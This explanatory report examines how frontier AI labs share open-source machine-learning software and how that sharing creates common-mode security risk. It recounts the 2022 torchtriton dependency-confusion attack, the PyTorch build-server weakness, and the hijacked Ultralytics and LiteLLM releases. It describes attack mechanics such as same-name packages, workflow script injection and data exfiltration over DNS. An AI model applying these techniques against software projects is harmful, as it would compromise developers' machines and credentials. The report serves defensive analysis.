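# Shared machine-learning software as a common security risk for frontier AI labs

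## What is a common-mode failure, and what software is involved?

Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, build those models with software that outsiders largely write and that their competitors also use. Much of it is open source, meaning anyone may read it, copy it and propose changes. Sharing software saves each lab a great deal of work, but it also lets one piece of bad code reach several labs at once.

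On 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of TanStack, a popular family of open-source libraries for building web applications. The malicious code reached two employees' devices at OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), and a developer's device at the French lab Mistral, according to a Mistral advisory (2026). TanStack has little to do with training models, but the two companies and their rivals also have other software in common.

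### The software under a model

A large model trains on thousands of specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), with several layers of software between the chips and the researcher. The lowest layer is the driver, which the operating system uses to control the chip. Above it is the chipmaker's toolkit. NVIDIA's is CUDA, which includes fast routines for matrix arithmetic. A companion library, NCCL, lets many GPUs combine their partial results during training. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that a driver update that changes one arithmetic routine can alter both how a model trains and what a finished model outputs.

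Compilers translate a model's mathematics into instructions that a particular chip can execute. Triton does this for PyTorch on GPUs, and XLA does it for JAX.

PyTorch and JAX are frameworks, the software researchers use to write, train and run models. A framework handles large arrays of numbers, including the model's weights, which training adjusts. In each training step, the framework runs the model on some data, measures the error, uses calculus to work out how a small change in each weight would change that error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. PyTorch users call the calculus step "autograd".

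Thousands of Python packages are used alongside the framework for simpler tasks, such as reading files or filling in text templates. Each is a dependency of any program that needs it, meaning software, usually written by other people, that the program cannot run without.

After training, serving software loads a model's weights onto chips and answers users' requests. One open-source example, vLLM, supports more than 200 model designs and runs on chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, as well as on Google's and Huawei's through plug-ins. PyPI Stats' *vllm* lists packages named openai, anthropic and mistral_common among the dependencies of version 0.12.0, so anyone who installed that version also installed code from three competing labs.

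The software involved also includes developer tools such as editors, installers, testing and monitoring systems, and containers, which pack a program together with everything it needs. Many teams start from a prebuilt container image that NVIDIA publishes. Cesarano and Monperrus note that when NVIDIA patches the image, it changes the environment of every training job and serving system built on it.

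Three kinds of system supply all these layers. A package registry is a public store from which programmers install packages, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A model hub is a public site that hosts models and datasets, chiefly Hugging Face. The files on a hub are harder to inspect than source code because they are huge and consist mostly of numbers. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds that a model's repository can also include code that runs when someone loads the model. A build pipeline is the automated system that tests, packages, signs and publishes a program. Pipelines are attractive targets because they hold the passwords and keys for registries. An attacker who controls a pipeline can add malicious code to a release that still carries a valid signature, because the genuine system produced it.

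### What one install command fetches

A researcher can install PyTorch on a new machine by typing `pip install torch`. The installer, pip, looks up that name on PyPI. Version 2.15.0, which the PyTorch team released on 28 October 2026, has 28 files there, one for each supported combination of operating system, processor and Python version. Pip picks the file that fits the machine, about 540 megabytes on an ordinary Linux server, and reads its list of dependencies.

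PyTorch's *torch 2.15.0* (2026) lists fourteen dependencies. Six are NVIDIA packages and one is Triton. The other seven are general-purpose tools from separate open-source projects, including SymPy for symbolic algebra, NetworkX for analysing networks and Jinja2 for text templates. Pip fetches all fourteen and reads each one's own list of dependencies. SymPy needs a package called mpmath, and Jinja2 needs one called MarkupSafe. The researcher didn't ask for these two packages, and PyTorch's maintainers don't publish them. Pip repeats the process until it finds no new packages. Whenever a program later loads one of the installed packages, Python runs that package's code with the same permissions as the researcher's own.

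Which versions PyTorch allows matters as much as which packages it requires. It requires one exact version of NVIDIA's neural-network library, but allows SymPy 1.13.3 or later and any version of Jinja2. On a fresh machine, pip normally installs the newest version allowed, so it would install a Jinja2 release uploaded an hour earlier. An organisation can avoid this by fixing its versions in advance or installing from a private copy of the registry. PyPI offers limited protection because it is, in its own description, "not a service for auditing" packages, although its staff and outside researchers remove malicious ones when they find them.

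Cesarano and Monperrus measured the dependencies of a whole AI system. They assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects covering data collection, training, serving and the underlying infrastructure, and included only projects with documented use in production. These projects list 4,664 direct dependencies. Following the dependency chains to their ends gives 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code, with nearly four additional lines for each one an operator deliberately chooses. No actual lab runs exactly this stack, which was built to include at least one project in every role, and a lab that writes its own tools would depend on less of it. The count is also too low in places, because it omits GPU drivers and does not follow the dependency chains of C and C++ programs beyond the first step.

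A long list of packages poses more shared risk if labs' lists overlap, and the evidence suggests heavy overlap, at least among open-source projects. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) summarises work by Tan and colleagues, who mapped the projects around PyTorch and TensorFlow, Google's older framework, and found that a significant number rely on a small set of critical packages. Dependency chains can also run very deep. *PyPitfall* (2025) found one package on PyPI with 117 dependencies spread over 23 levels, the most extreme case in the registry. The critical packages matter more for shared risk than the longest chain does, because a flaw in a package at the end of one obscure chain would affect almost nobody.

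### Attacks through trusted software

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or files they already trust. The attacker compromises something upstream, such as a maintainer's account or a build pipeline, and the victims' own installers then download the compromised files. In the TanStack case, the attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). OpenAI's notice described a wider shift by attackers from single companies to the dependencies and tools that many companies share.

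AI systems give such attackers an additional motive. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a review from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, divides the places to attack into models, data, software infrastructure, run-time environments and hardware. Smith and Ingram argue that an intruder in any of these may want to steal data, as before, or to change what the AI system outputs. Academic research has mostly studied mathematical attacks, such as subtly altering inputs to fool a model. Smith and Ingram consider ordinary intrusion more practical in many cases, provided the attacker already has access to the system. A poisoned package is one way to get that access.

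### Common-mode failure

Engineers were using the term "common-mode failure" long before anyone trained a large model. Suppose a plant has two pumps, one as a backup for the other, and each is out of order one day in a hundred. If they break down independently, both are out one day in ten thousand. If they also share a power supply that fails one day in a thousand, the plant loses both pumps about eleven times as often, and a third pump on the same supply would hardly help.

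A common-mode failure is the failure of two or more systems "in the same manner or mode due to a single event or cause", according to a 2014 entry in Electropedia, the standard dictionary of electrical engineering. The IEC, the international standards body that publishes the dictionary, also defines common cause failure, in which a single cause makes items fail that engineers would otherwise consider independent. This wider term suits software better, because one bad package might leak a password at one company and crash a training job at another.

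*Resolution of Generic Issue 145, Actions to Reduce Common-Cause Failures* (1999), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reviews common-cause events at American reactors between 1980 and 1995. In one, staff drained the fuel tanks of every emergency diesel generator at the same time for a chemistry test. In another, the circuit breakers for redundant pumps were all still disconnected when the plant moved from shutdown to power. The NRC's database lists 280 shared-cause events for pumps, including partial ones, and 3,507 independent failures. Shared-cause events were much rarer, but risk studies routinely found them to be important contributors to the risk of core damage, because they disable the backup equipment that protects against independent failures.

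The NRC uses the term "coupling factor" for a similarity in hardware, maintenance, environment or operation that makes a group of components vulnerable to the same cause. Contaminated fuel that disables every generator is an environmental example. Two labs that install the same package on the same update schedule also have coupling factors.

The comparison with pumps is limited because labs are not backups for one another, so a simultaneous failure does not remove a backup in the way that a dead power supply does. The NRC's events were also mostly faults of maintenance, design or procedure, whereas an attacker can choose a package because many targets use it. In both cases, however, it is a mistake to assume that failures are independent. Estimating each lab's risk separately and multiplying the results understates the chance of several failing together, and a probability model is needed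 to calculate by how much.

### When a shared component harms several labs

Sharing a package is common and usually harmless. For a bad version to harm several labs together, three conditions have to hold.

A common-mode failure requires the labs to use the same component in a form that the bad version affects. A malicious release may work on only one operating system, and a lab may run its own modified copy, so labs that share a component may not all be affected. Labs that choose different frameworks can still share a driver or a small package lower in the software stack.

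For a common-mode failure, the labs must also install the bad version during the same period. Under a similar requirement in a later NRC report on its database, failures count as common-cause events only if they happen close enough together to put the plant's task in doubt. In software, the exposure window, the time during which a malicious version is available to install, is often short. Mistral's compromised Python package stayed on PyPI for roughly three hours. A lab whose automated systems install fresh packages all day would probably install a bad version in that time, while a lab that updates weekly would probably miss it. Copies can remain after the window closes, and Mistral's advisory also counts as affected anyone who still has the bad version in a container image or package cache.

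Finally, a path must lead from the component to something valuable at each lab. The path may be direct, as when the code runs on a machine that stores a model. More often it has several steps. For example, malicious code on a laptop might steal the password to a code repository that contains keys to other systems. In May, attackers stole some credentials from OpenAI's repositories, but the company found no evidence that they had reached its production systems or intellectual property.

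An accidental bug can meet all three conditions, just as an attack can. They differ on the third because an attacker deliberately looks for the path.

### Weight security and training integrity

At a frontier lab, one of the two most important things at the end of such a path is the model's weights, which are its trained parameters. Weight security means keeping them from being copied or stolen. Training may be very expensive, but it produces a set of files. The developer cannot recall a copy of those files, and whoever obtains one can run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions.

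The other is the training process. Training integrity is the assurance that training did what its developers intended, with no hidden change. A breach leaves the lab with a different model from the one it meant to build, though nothing has been taken and the developers may not know.

A reproducible build can detect hidden changes to ordinary software. An independent party compiles the same source code in the same environment and compares the result, bit for bit, with the published program, and a mismatch reveals tampering. Cesarano and Monperrus explain why this test fails for trained models. Computers round off long numbers, so the order of addition affects the sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 10 quadrillion and then subtracting 10 quadrillion gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. GPUs do not always add in the same order, and the tiny differences compound over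 millions of training steps, so two untampered runs of the same procedure end with different weights. A digital fingerprint of the finished file can prove that nobody altered it afterwards, but it is not evidence of how the training went. Cesarano and Monperrus propose checking repeatable stages, such as data preparation, in the ordinary way and using special safeguards only for the training step, though they note that some of those safeguards do not yet exist at the scale of frontier training.

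A framework affects both weight security and training integrity. It loads the weights into memory, updates them and saves them to disk, so code running in the framework's process already has access to them. The same process computes the error and calculates how much to change each weight, so a hidden change there could alter what the model learns. Jinja2 and SymPy do none of this work, but a program that loads them alongside PyTorch ordinarily runs them in the same process, with the same access to its memory. TanStack's code, on an employee's laptop, would have needed several further steps to gain similar access.

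## How much software do the frontier labs share?

A bad release of a software component can harm several labs at once only if they all use that component. The framework has the most direct access to a model of any component, and four leading American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, use PyTorch, JAX or both. Their software overlaps more below the framework, where a few tools turn models into instructions for chips.

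Labs sometimes state in a model card, the document they publish alongside a model, which software they trained it with. Job advertisements are weaker evidence of what a lab uses, because some of the skills they list may be for software the lab is only trying out. But advertisements are often more recent, and they cover internal systems that model cards leave out.

### What four labs have disclosed

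OpenAI adopted PyTorch as its standard framework in 2020 and was still using it five years later. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company trained these two models, whose weights anyone can download, with PyTorch on NVIDIA H100 chips. It used Triton for the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a chip. Neither was OpenAI's strongest model at the time, so the card is only indirect evidence about the others. A 2026 OpenAI job advertisement, *Research Infrastructure Engineer, Training Systems*, is more direct evidence. The job is on a team that works on frontier models, and it involves debugging problems in Python, PyTorch and the networks and storage beneath them.

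For serving models, OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Inference*, an undated job advertisement, gives vLLM and Triton as examples of the company's internal infrastructure. For a related job, OpenAI wants people who know PyTorch, CUDA and NCCL or can learn them quickly. OpenAI also used Ray, an open-source system that spreads work over many machines, to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who collects the company's disclosures. Lockwood finds it unclear whether OpenAI has trained models with Ray since.

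OpenAI has also designed a chip, Jalapeño, for serving models. Although a lab with its own chip could in principle write all the software for it from scratch, OpenAI programs Jalapeño in Gluon, its extension of Triton, according to *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The rest of the software is more private. OpenAI has an internal serving engine, Teacup, and its coding models now write many of the kernels. Shan and colleagues suggest that if the chip succeeds, the industry will have less need of universal compilers. Labs might then share less low-level software, although Jalapeño won't enter volume production until 2027.

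Anthropic uses both PyTorch and JAX. It runs Claude on chips from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon, and each kind needs its own tuning. A third-party copy of Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a web page that summarises its models, lists PyTorch, JAX and Triton as development software for Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model. The summaries that Anthropic (2026) has since published for three models released in September and October don't list development software. Anthropic's job advertisement *Performance Engineer, GPU* (2025), updated in August 2026, lists CUDA, NCCL, Triton, XLA and the internals of both frameworks as useful experience. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic uses a custom serving engine on Amazon's chips and writes all its own kernels for them.

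Google develops JAX. In November 2025, two Google managers wrote that Anthropic, xAI and Apple use JAX as "one of the tools" for building their models (Iyer and Kilaru, 2025). Their article, *Building production AI on Google Cloud TPUs with JAX*, describes the software that Google offers for its own chips, called TPUs. It also mentions Pathways, Google's system for running one computation across tens of thousands of chips. The article is about products for cloud customers and doesn't mention Gemini, so it supports only a general conclusion about Google's own models.

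xAI, which is now SpaceXAI, was unusually direct. xAI's *Hardcore Engineer*, an undated advertisement for people to work on pretraining, includes a list headed as the team's technology: Python, Rust, C++, JAX, XLA, NCCL, CUDA and Triton. More recent advertisements are consistent with that list. SpaceXAI's *Member of Technical Staff* seeks people who know Python, JAX, Rust or C++ to work on a training framework. For engineers who run models during training, SpaceXAI gives PyTorch, JAX and CUDA as examples of suitable experience.

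| Lab | Framework | Other named components | Sources, newest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PyTorch | Triton, Gluon, vLLM, CUDA, NCCL; Ray for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Shan and colleagues, August 2026; OpenAI, training advertisement, 2026; OpenAI, model card, August 2025; OpenAI, serving advertisement, undated; Lockwood, undated |
| Anthropic | PyTorch and JAX | Triton, XLA, CUDA, NCCL; a custom serving engine on Amazon's chips | Anthropic, advertisement, updated August 2026; Anthropic, Opus 4.7 summary, 2026; SemiAnalysis, undated |
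| Google | JAX | XLA, Pathways; vLLM for cloud customers | Iyer and Kilaru, November 2025 |
| xAI (SpaceXAI) | JAX, with some PyTorch | XLA, Triton, CUDA, NCCL | SpaceXAI and SpaceXAI, advertisements, undated; xAI, earlier advertisement, undated |

Other labs supply some of the shared software. Meta created PyTorch, and vLLM depends on Mistral's package mistral_common. Chinese labs such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, the maker of Qwen, publish model weights that other companies run on the same serving programs. Amazon, for example, serves DeepSeek and Qwen models with its own version of vLLM, according to SemiAnalysis.

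### Where the two frameworks meet

A lab that chose JAX to avoid the risks of PyTorch would still share a good deal of software with PyTorch users. On NVIDIA hardware, both frameworks depend on CUDA, and large training jobs in either one commonly use NCCL. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all mention Triton in their disclosures. Philippe Tillet created Triton as a graduate student at Harvard and then joined OpenAI, which released version 1.0 in 2021. Anthropic and xAI therefore use a tool that a competitor helped develop, and they also depend on XLA, which comes from Google.

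In August and September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse, and Anthropic traced the problem to three separate bugs. One was in XLA, a compiler Anthropic did not write (InfoQ, 2025). When a model chooses its next word, the serving software first narrows the options to the few most probable ones. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method for this step on TPUs, and a hidden bug made XLA compile it incorrectly. The error affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

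This accident is evidence that a lab depended on a rival's component, but not that several labs failed. The bug was in the version of XLA that produces code for TPUs. A lab running JAX on NVIDIA chips uses a different part of the compiler and would probably not have been affected.

A lab could train a model in JAX and still run PyTorch by serving the model with vLLM. The PyTorch Foundation, which oversees vLLM, describes it as deeply integrated with PyTorch, which vLLM uses as a common interface to many makers' chips. Google, which develops JAX, offers vLLM to its cloud customers.

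The two frameworks also share Python and its packages. JAX requires NumPy, the standard library for numerical arrays, and much of the data-handling code that people write for PyTorch uses it too. Outside Google, developers can install the main JAX tools with a single pip command, much as they install PyTorch. That command fetches several separately published packages, including Optax, which provides the rules for updating a model's weights during training, and Orbax, which saves them to disk. PyTorch includes both functions in its main package. JAX users who install these tools therefore rely on more than one package with direct access to the weights, and a hijacked release of any of them could be as serious as a hijacked release of the framework.

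### Who controls the shared components

Meta handed control of PyTorch to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, in 2022. The PyTorch Foundation began taking on other projects in 2025. It now hosts six, according to its *Driving the Future of Open Source AI*: PyTorch, vLLM, Ray, DeepSpeed, Helion and Safetensors. DeepSpeed is a library for training very large models, and Helion is a language for writing kernels. Safetensors, which came from Hugging Face, is a file format for weights. Ray came from Anyscale, the company founded by its creators. In the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray*, Anyscale presents the transfer as a commitment to open governance.

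A foundation makes it harder for one company to steer a project for its own benefit or to close it, but does little to reduce the number of users a bad release would reach. JAX is not run by a foundation, and Google still leads its development, so Anthropic and xAI get a central part of their software from a direct competitor.

Labs have also begun to buy the makers of general programming tools. Anthropic acquired Bun on 2 December 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic acquires Bun*). Bun runs programs written in JavaScript, the main language of the web, and installs their packages. It had more than 7 million downloads a month when Anthropic bought it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had used Bun since July. Anthropic promised to keep Bun open source under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and modify it.

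On 19 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement to buy Astral, subject to regulatory approval. Astral makes uv, which installs Python packages and manages a project's dependencies, as well as Ruff and ty, which check code for mistakes. Astral reported hundreds of millions of downloads a month for the three tools together. OpenAI plans to connect them more closely with Codex, its coding agent, and has said it will keep supporting the open-source versions. Willison (2026) described the tools as "increasingly load-bearing" for Python in *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty*.

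The purchases matter to rival labs mostly because of who controls new releases. An installer decides which files reach a machine, and it runs with the permissions of whoever starts it. Once the deal closes, a competitor's engineers who update uv would be installing a program that OpenAI staff publish. Someone who broke into OpenAI might then look for a way into uv's build pipeline, and from there into other labs' machines. Attackers who want a lab's secrets already have a reason to target OpenAI, and the purchase would give them another.

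Python developers raised a related concern in *OpenAI to acquire Astral*, a thread on the language's discussion forum, about python-build-standalone, a ready-to-run copy of Python that Astral maintains and many installers use. One participant thought it would be "a real problem" for a single company to own it, and hoped that Python's own website would host it instead. The same person recalled that people had first discussed moving it because one volunteer was maintaining it alone. A large company can pay for more maintainers and better security than a volunteer can, so the acquisition might make a bad release less likely even though it makes rivals more dependent on OpenAI.

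The open licences let rivals continue from the last version they trust. Switching to other tools would be inconvenient but feasible, because pip remains available and other programs can run JavaScript. Another contributor to the *OpenAI to acquire Astral* discussion extended the worry to GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where much open-source development takes place and which few projects could easily leave.

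### Private copies and update delays

Public lists of components show what software the labs might share. How much they actually share depends on which versions each lab runs and whether it has modified them.

Amazon's private version of vLLM is a fork, a separate copy of a program that its owner changes independently of the original. Amazon's engineers choose when to bring in changes from the public project, so neither a malicious release nor a security fix would reach them automatically. Any flaw in the code when they copied it would also remain until someone removed it. Different programs can share flaws too, because developers of one serving program sometimes copy code from another.

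Custom software reduces sharing more than a fork does. Anthropic's serving engine for Amazon's chips and OpenAI's Teacup are probably safe from a hijacked release of vLLM if they don't install it as a dependency. Both may still use ordinary Python packages for logging, networking or reading files. Lockwood notes that OpenAI keeps its code in one large private repository, but that alone doesn't show how outside packages enter it.

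Many companies also keep an internal mirror, a private copy of a public registry, and install packages only from there. The mirror's settings determine how long a new release waits before staff can install it. A week's wait would keep out a malicious package that PyPI removes within hours, but it would only delay infection if nobody notices the malicious code for a month. A lab may also apply different rules to its laptops and its training machines, or change its rules after an incident, as OpenAI has done by tightening its controls on packages.

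Labs have good reason to keep such settings private, since they would help an attacker. They rarely publish other details of their infrastructure either. When Anthropic explained its 2025 bugs, it wrote, "We don't typically share this level of technical detail about our infrastructure" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Attacks can supply some of the evidence about shared software that job advertisements don't. The TanStack attack reached devices at both OpenAI and Mistral, so for a short time in May 2026 both companies had machines that installed new releases of the same packages within hours.

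## What happened to PyTorch's nightly builds in 2022?

Over Christmas 2022, some people who installed a nightly build of PyTorch also installed a program that could copy files from their computers. The project produces nightly builds automatically from its latest code for people who want to try new features early. The attack did not affect the stable releases that most users install.

From 25 to 30 December 2022, people who used pip to install a PyTorch nightly build on Linux got the wrong version of a package called torchtriton. PyTorch had its own package of that name, a copy of the Triton compiler, but pip fetched one that someone outside the project had uploaded to PyPI. The developers learned of the problem at about 16:40 GMT on Friday 30 December, and PyTorch published a notice the next day (PyTorch, 2022).

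### Two sources and one name

PyTorch kept its nightly builds, and the real torchtriton, on its own package registry, or index. Python's default index is PyPI. *PEP 766* (Sarahan, 2024), a proposal discussed by Python's developers, gives several reasons for projects to run their own index. For example, PyPI limits file sizes, and a framework may need separate builds for different GPUs. Users of these indexes generally want to keep PyPI as a source too.

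PyTorch designed its index for use alongside PyPI but had not registered the name torchtriton there (Stufft, 2023, *PEP 708*), so anyone else could. Once someone did, two unrelated packages shared the name, and pip could not determine which one the user expected.

When pip is given several sources, it pools the files with the right name from all of them and picks the best match. According to pip's documentation, no source has priority, and pip installs the latest version that meets the requirements, so PyTorch's statement that PyPI "takes precedence" is not quite right. For example, a private index might have version 1.4 of a package while PyPI has version 2.0 of an unrelated package with the same name. If the user hasn't asked for a particular version, pip installs the one from PyPI.

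This is dependency confusion, an attack in which an installer fetches a public package with the same name as the intended one. According to Tzachi Zornstain of the security firm Checkmarx, quoted in Tech Monitor, the technique came to light in 2021 and attackers had already used it several times on PyPI and npm. The uploader of torchtriton did not need to break into PyTorch's systems or PyPI's.

### What the package collected

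The package on PyPI included the real package's normal functions, so a user would probably not have noticed anything wrong. PyTorch found that it also contained a program that recorded the computer's name, the user's name, the current folder and the environment variables, which are settings that often include access tokens for online services. The program also read the first 1,000 files in the user's home folder and everything in the folder that holds SSH keys, which let a user log in to other machines without typing a password. It sent all this out in encrypted DNS queries, which computers normally use to look up internet addresses.

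The program only uploaded files smaller than 99,999 bytes, so it could not have directly copied a large model's weights, which take up many gigabytes. But SSH keys are far below the limit, and a stolen key might have let someone log in to a machine that stored a model.

The program ran only when other code imported the triton package, not when the package was installed. PyTorch did not import it by default, which probably spared many people, but nightly users were more likely than most to import Triton. One participant in *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, noted that TorchDynamo was an important reason to try the nightly version. TorchDynamo is part of the compiler PyTorch was preparing for version 2.0, and that compiler uses Triton on GPUs.

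PyTorch's notice gives no download count. SC Media cited BleepingComputer's figure of more than 2,300 downloads, and iTnews' *Python's PyPI registry suffers another supply-chain attack* cited an average of just over 2,700 a week from the security firm Snyk. Neither figure is a count of victims, because automated systems also download packages and many people who installed torchtriton may never have imported it. In Dark Reading's *Cyberattackers Torch Python Machine Learning Project*, Paul Ducklin of the security firm Sophos guessed that most PyTorch users escaped because they didn't use nightly builds, were on holiday, or both.

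### Was the uploader a researcher?

The uploader had written on the package's PyPI page that it was not the real torchtriton and was there "to discover dependency confusion vulnerabilities". In a longer message on the domain that received the data, the uploader claimed that the program sent only metadata, such as the computer's name and current folder, to identify vulnerable companies and warn them. But PyTorch analyzed the program and found that it also took file contents.

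On 1 January the uploader apologised in a statement that SC Media reprinted. The uploader said that in earlier tests a computer's name, user name and folder had often not been enough to identify the machine's owner, so this time the program took more. The uploader called that a wrong decision and promised that all the data was gone. The uploader also said they had sent a report to Facebook, Meta's former name, on 29 December, offered to hand over the package, and reported to other affected companies through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws.

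Parts of this account favour the uploader, since a thief has little reason to label a package as fake or report it to the victims. Yotam Perkal of the security firm Rezilion accepted that the case was not malicious, because the uploader had reported the problem before publication, but he thought it crossed the ethical limits of research. Zornstain answered that calling oneself a researcher "does not give someone permission to engage in malicious activity".

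The list of stolen data does not settle whether the uploader was a researcher, as claimed. Private SSH keys are of little use for identifying a company, and the program also took the user's Git configuration, which usually includes an email address and would often have been enough to identify one. But a careless researcher might copy a whole folder rather than choose files. The report to Facebook, if it happened as described, came up to four days after the package began collecting data. Dark Reading noted that other attackers have posed as misunderstood researchers. When the cloud-security company Wiz last edited its incident database entry in October 2025, the entry still relied only on the uploader's word about intent and about deleting the data.

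Ducklin objected to calling the incident a "false alarm", arguing that the program had scrambled the data rather than encrypting it, so anyone who recorded the traffic in transit could read it. PyTorch, however, described the queries as encrypted. If Ducklin is right, the exposure did not end when the uploader deleted the data, and affected users needed new SSH keys even if the uploader meant no harm.

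If the uploader's account is true, one package also reached several companies within about five days. The uploader did not name the others, so the account is not evidence that any particular AI lab was among them.

### How PyTorch responded

PyTorch's developers removed torchtriton from the nightly builds' dependencies on the evening of 30 December. A forum user found the change in the project's code, timestamped 22:49 GMT, about six hours after PyTorch learned of the attack. PyTorch renamed its own package to pytorch-triton and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI under the new name to prevent a repeat of the attack. It also withdrew every nightly build that depended on torchtriton, and asked PyPI's security team to delete the malicious version and transfer the torchtriton name to PyTorch.

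A moderator in the forum thread called placeholders the common defence and noted that NVIDIA uses them for its CUDA packages. Each placeholder protects only one name, so a company has to remember every package it uses internally. Stufft adds that a generic name may already belong to someone else and that some registries don't let people reserve names they aren't using.

### What Python's installers do now

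Stufft's February 2023 proposal cites torchtriton as an example and is meant to protect users without any effort on their part. It would let an index or a project's owner declare that packages on two indexes are the same project. If an installer found the same name on two indexes without such a declaration, it would stop with an error instead of choosing one.

Paul Moore, the developer responsible for the decision, accepted the proposal provisionally, on condition that PyPI, at least one other index and pip all implemented it. PyPI added its part in 2024, but the others did not. One developer later said that installers gained little from the feature until indexes such as PyTorch's published the declarations, and that indexes gained nothing from publishing them until installers used them. A PyPI administrator found that only 13 of the 880 entries in the new field pointed to another index.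 Most people had used the field to link to their source code.

In *Proposal*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, Moore (2026) argued that the unfinished standard, PEP 708, was also holding up other solutions, because people could reasonably ask the developers of any alternative why they didn't just implement PEP 708. One participant suggested adding support for it to NVIDIA's index to break the deadlock. Moore did not want a project's progress to depend on the threat of rejection, and formally rejected the standard in spring 2026.

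Meanwhile uv, Astral's installer, had taken a simpler approach. It searches indexes in order, stops at the first one that has the package, and by default searches PyPI last. In the example above, it would install version 1.4 from the private index. Astral's *Package indexes* gives the torchtriton attack as an example of what this rule should prevent. Users can choose pip's behaviour with a setting whose name begins with "unsafe". Astral's *Compatibility with pip and pip-tools* presents uv as a replacement for common uses of pip, and a team that switches gets the stricter rule by default. Pipenv, another Python tool, now ties packages from extra sources to a particular index.

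Sarahan points out that an installer that searches indexes in order will use an older version from a preferred index even when PyPI has a newer one, so users may miss updates, including security fixes. Some developers in Moore's thread also objected that users have to set the order themselves, whereas Stufft's proposal would have worked without configuration.

Pip has not changed its default. Its documentation still described the pooled search in July 2026, and *Announcement* (2026), from PyPA, the group that maintains pip, lists no change to it among the highlights of version 26.2. A participant in Moore's thread described a priority order as "planned in pip". The default is harmless for people who use only PyPI, as most do when installing a stable PyTorch release, but it matters for those who add another index, such as PyTorch's, which Astral's instructions use as their example.

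Pip 26.1 added a different protection, which lets users refuse packages until they have been public for a set time, according to InfoQ's *Pip 26.1 Ships Dependency Cooldowns and Experimental Lockfile Support* (2026). A one-week wait would have kept out the malicious torchtriton, which PyTorch discovered within about five days. However, the wait works only if the index publishes upload times, and a participant in Moore's thread noted that PyTorch's index did not.

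### The weakness in PyTorch's build servers

The torchtriton uploader never had access to PyTorch's own systems. Two security researchers, Adnan Khan and John Stawinski, gained access in 2023 and published their findings in early 2024. PyTorch ran some of its automated build jobs on its own servers, and its settings allowed certain outsiders to run code there without a maintainer's approval. Khan and Stawinski used this to obtain credentials the project used, according to SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks*. The credentials gave access to more than 93 of PyTorch's code repositories. Stawinski wrote that an attacker could have uploaded malicious releases and might have been able to add code to PyTorch's main branch, the copy of the source code that developers prepare releases from.

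The researchers reported the problem to Meta in August 2023. Two months later Meta told them it considered the issue mitigated, and it eventually paid them a $5,000 reward. Willison (2024) described the problem as "now handled". SecurityWeek lists two general remedies, requiring approval for every change from an outside contributor and running build jobs on isolated, single-use machines.

None of the published accounts reports that anyone else used the weakness. Linux Adictos reports that the researchers believe they found it before any attacker did. This is only moderately reassuring, because SecurityWeek reports that the researchers kept access to a build server without raising suspicion, and an earlier intruder might have done the same.

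This weakness could have caused much more damage than the torchtriton package did. A malicious release made with the project's own credentials could have reached users of stable versions as well as nightly ones. Neither a placeholder on PyPI nor uv's search order would have stopped it, because it would have come from the right source under the right name. Attackers have since hijacked real releases of other popular AI packages.

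## How have popular AI packages been hijacked since?

In a release hijack, attackers publish a malicious version of a real package through the package's own accounts or build pipeline. The torchtriton attack depended on two packages having the same name, but a release hijack involves only one, so the installer can fetch the right package and still get the malicious version.

Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, often with names that resemble popular ones. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) treats hijacks as a separate class, in which attackers insert malware into packages that many people already use. Some attackers get in through a project's poorly protected code repository, release process or accounts. Others use keys stolen from the machines of developers who installed a malicious release. The malware in each hijacked package can steal the keys to more packages, and PyPI expects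 this cycle to continue as long as it keeps producing credentials.

An early AI example is Ultralytics, a computer-vision package that attackers hijacked in December 2024. It had 80 million downloads a month, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. The attackers got in by injecting a script into the project's automated workflows on GitHub, which is possible when a workflow copies an outsider's text, such as the title of a proposed change, into a command. In 2026 attackers hijacked LiteLLM twice and PyTorch Lightning once.

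### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source library and server that gives programs a single interface to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many other providers. A company that runs the server stores the keys for all its providers there. Cornelißen calls these the most valuable keys in an AI system (*LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, 2026). PyPI records 15 to 20 million installs of LiteLLM a week.

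The March attack began with Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security that software projects run to check their own code and dependencies. On 19 March attackers changed the version labels in the repository of Trivy's GitHub add-on to point to a malicious release, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. SOCRadar (2026) traces the whole chain of attacks to one credential that someone had replaced but not fully revoked.

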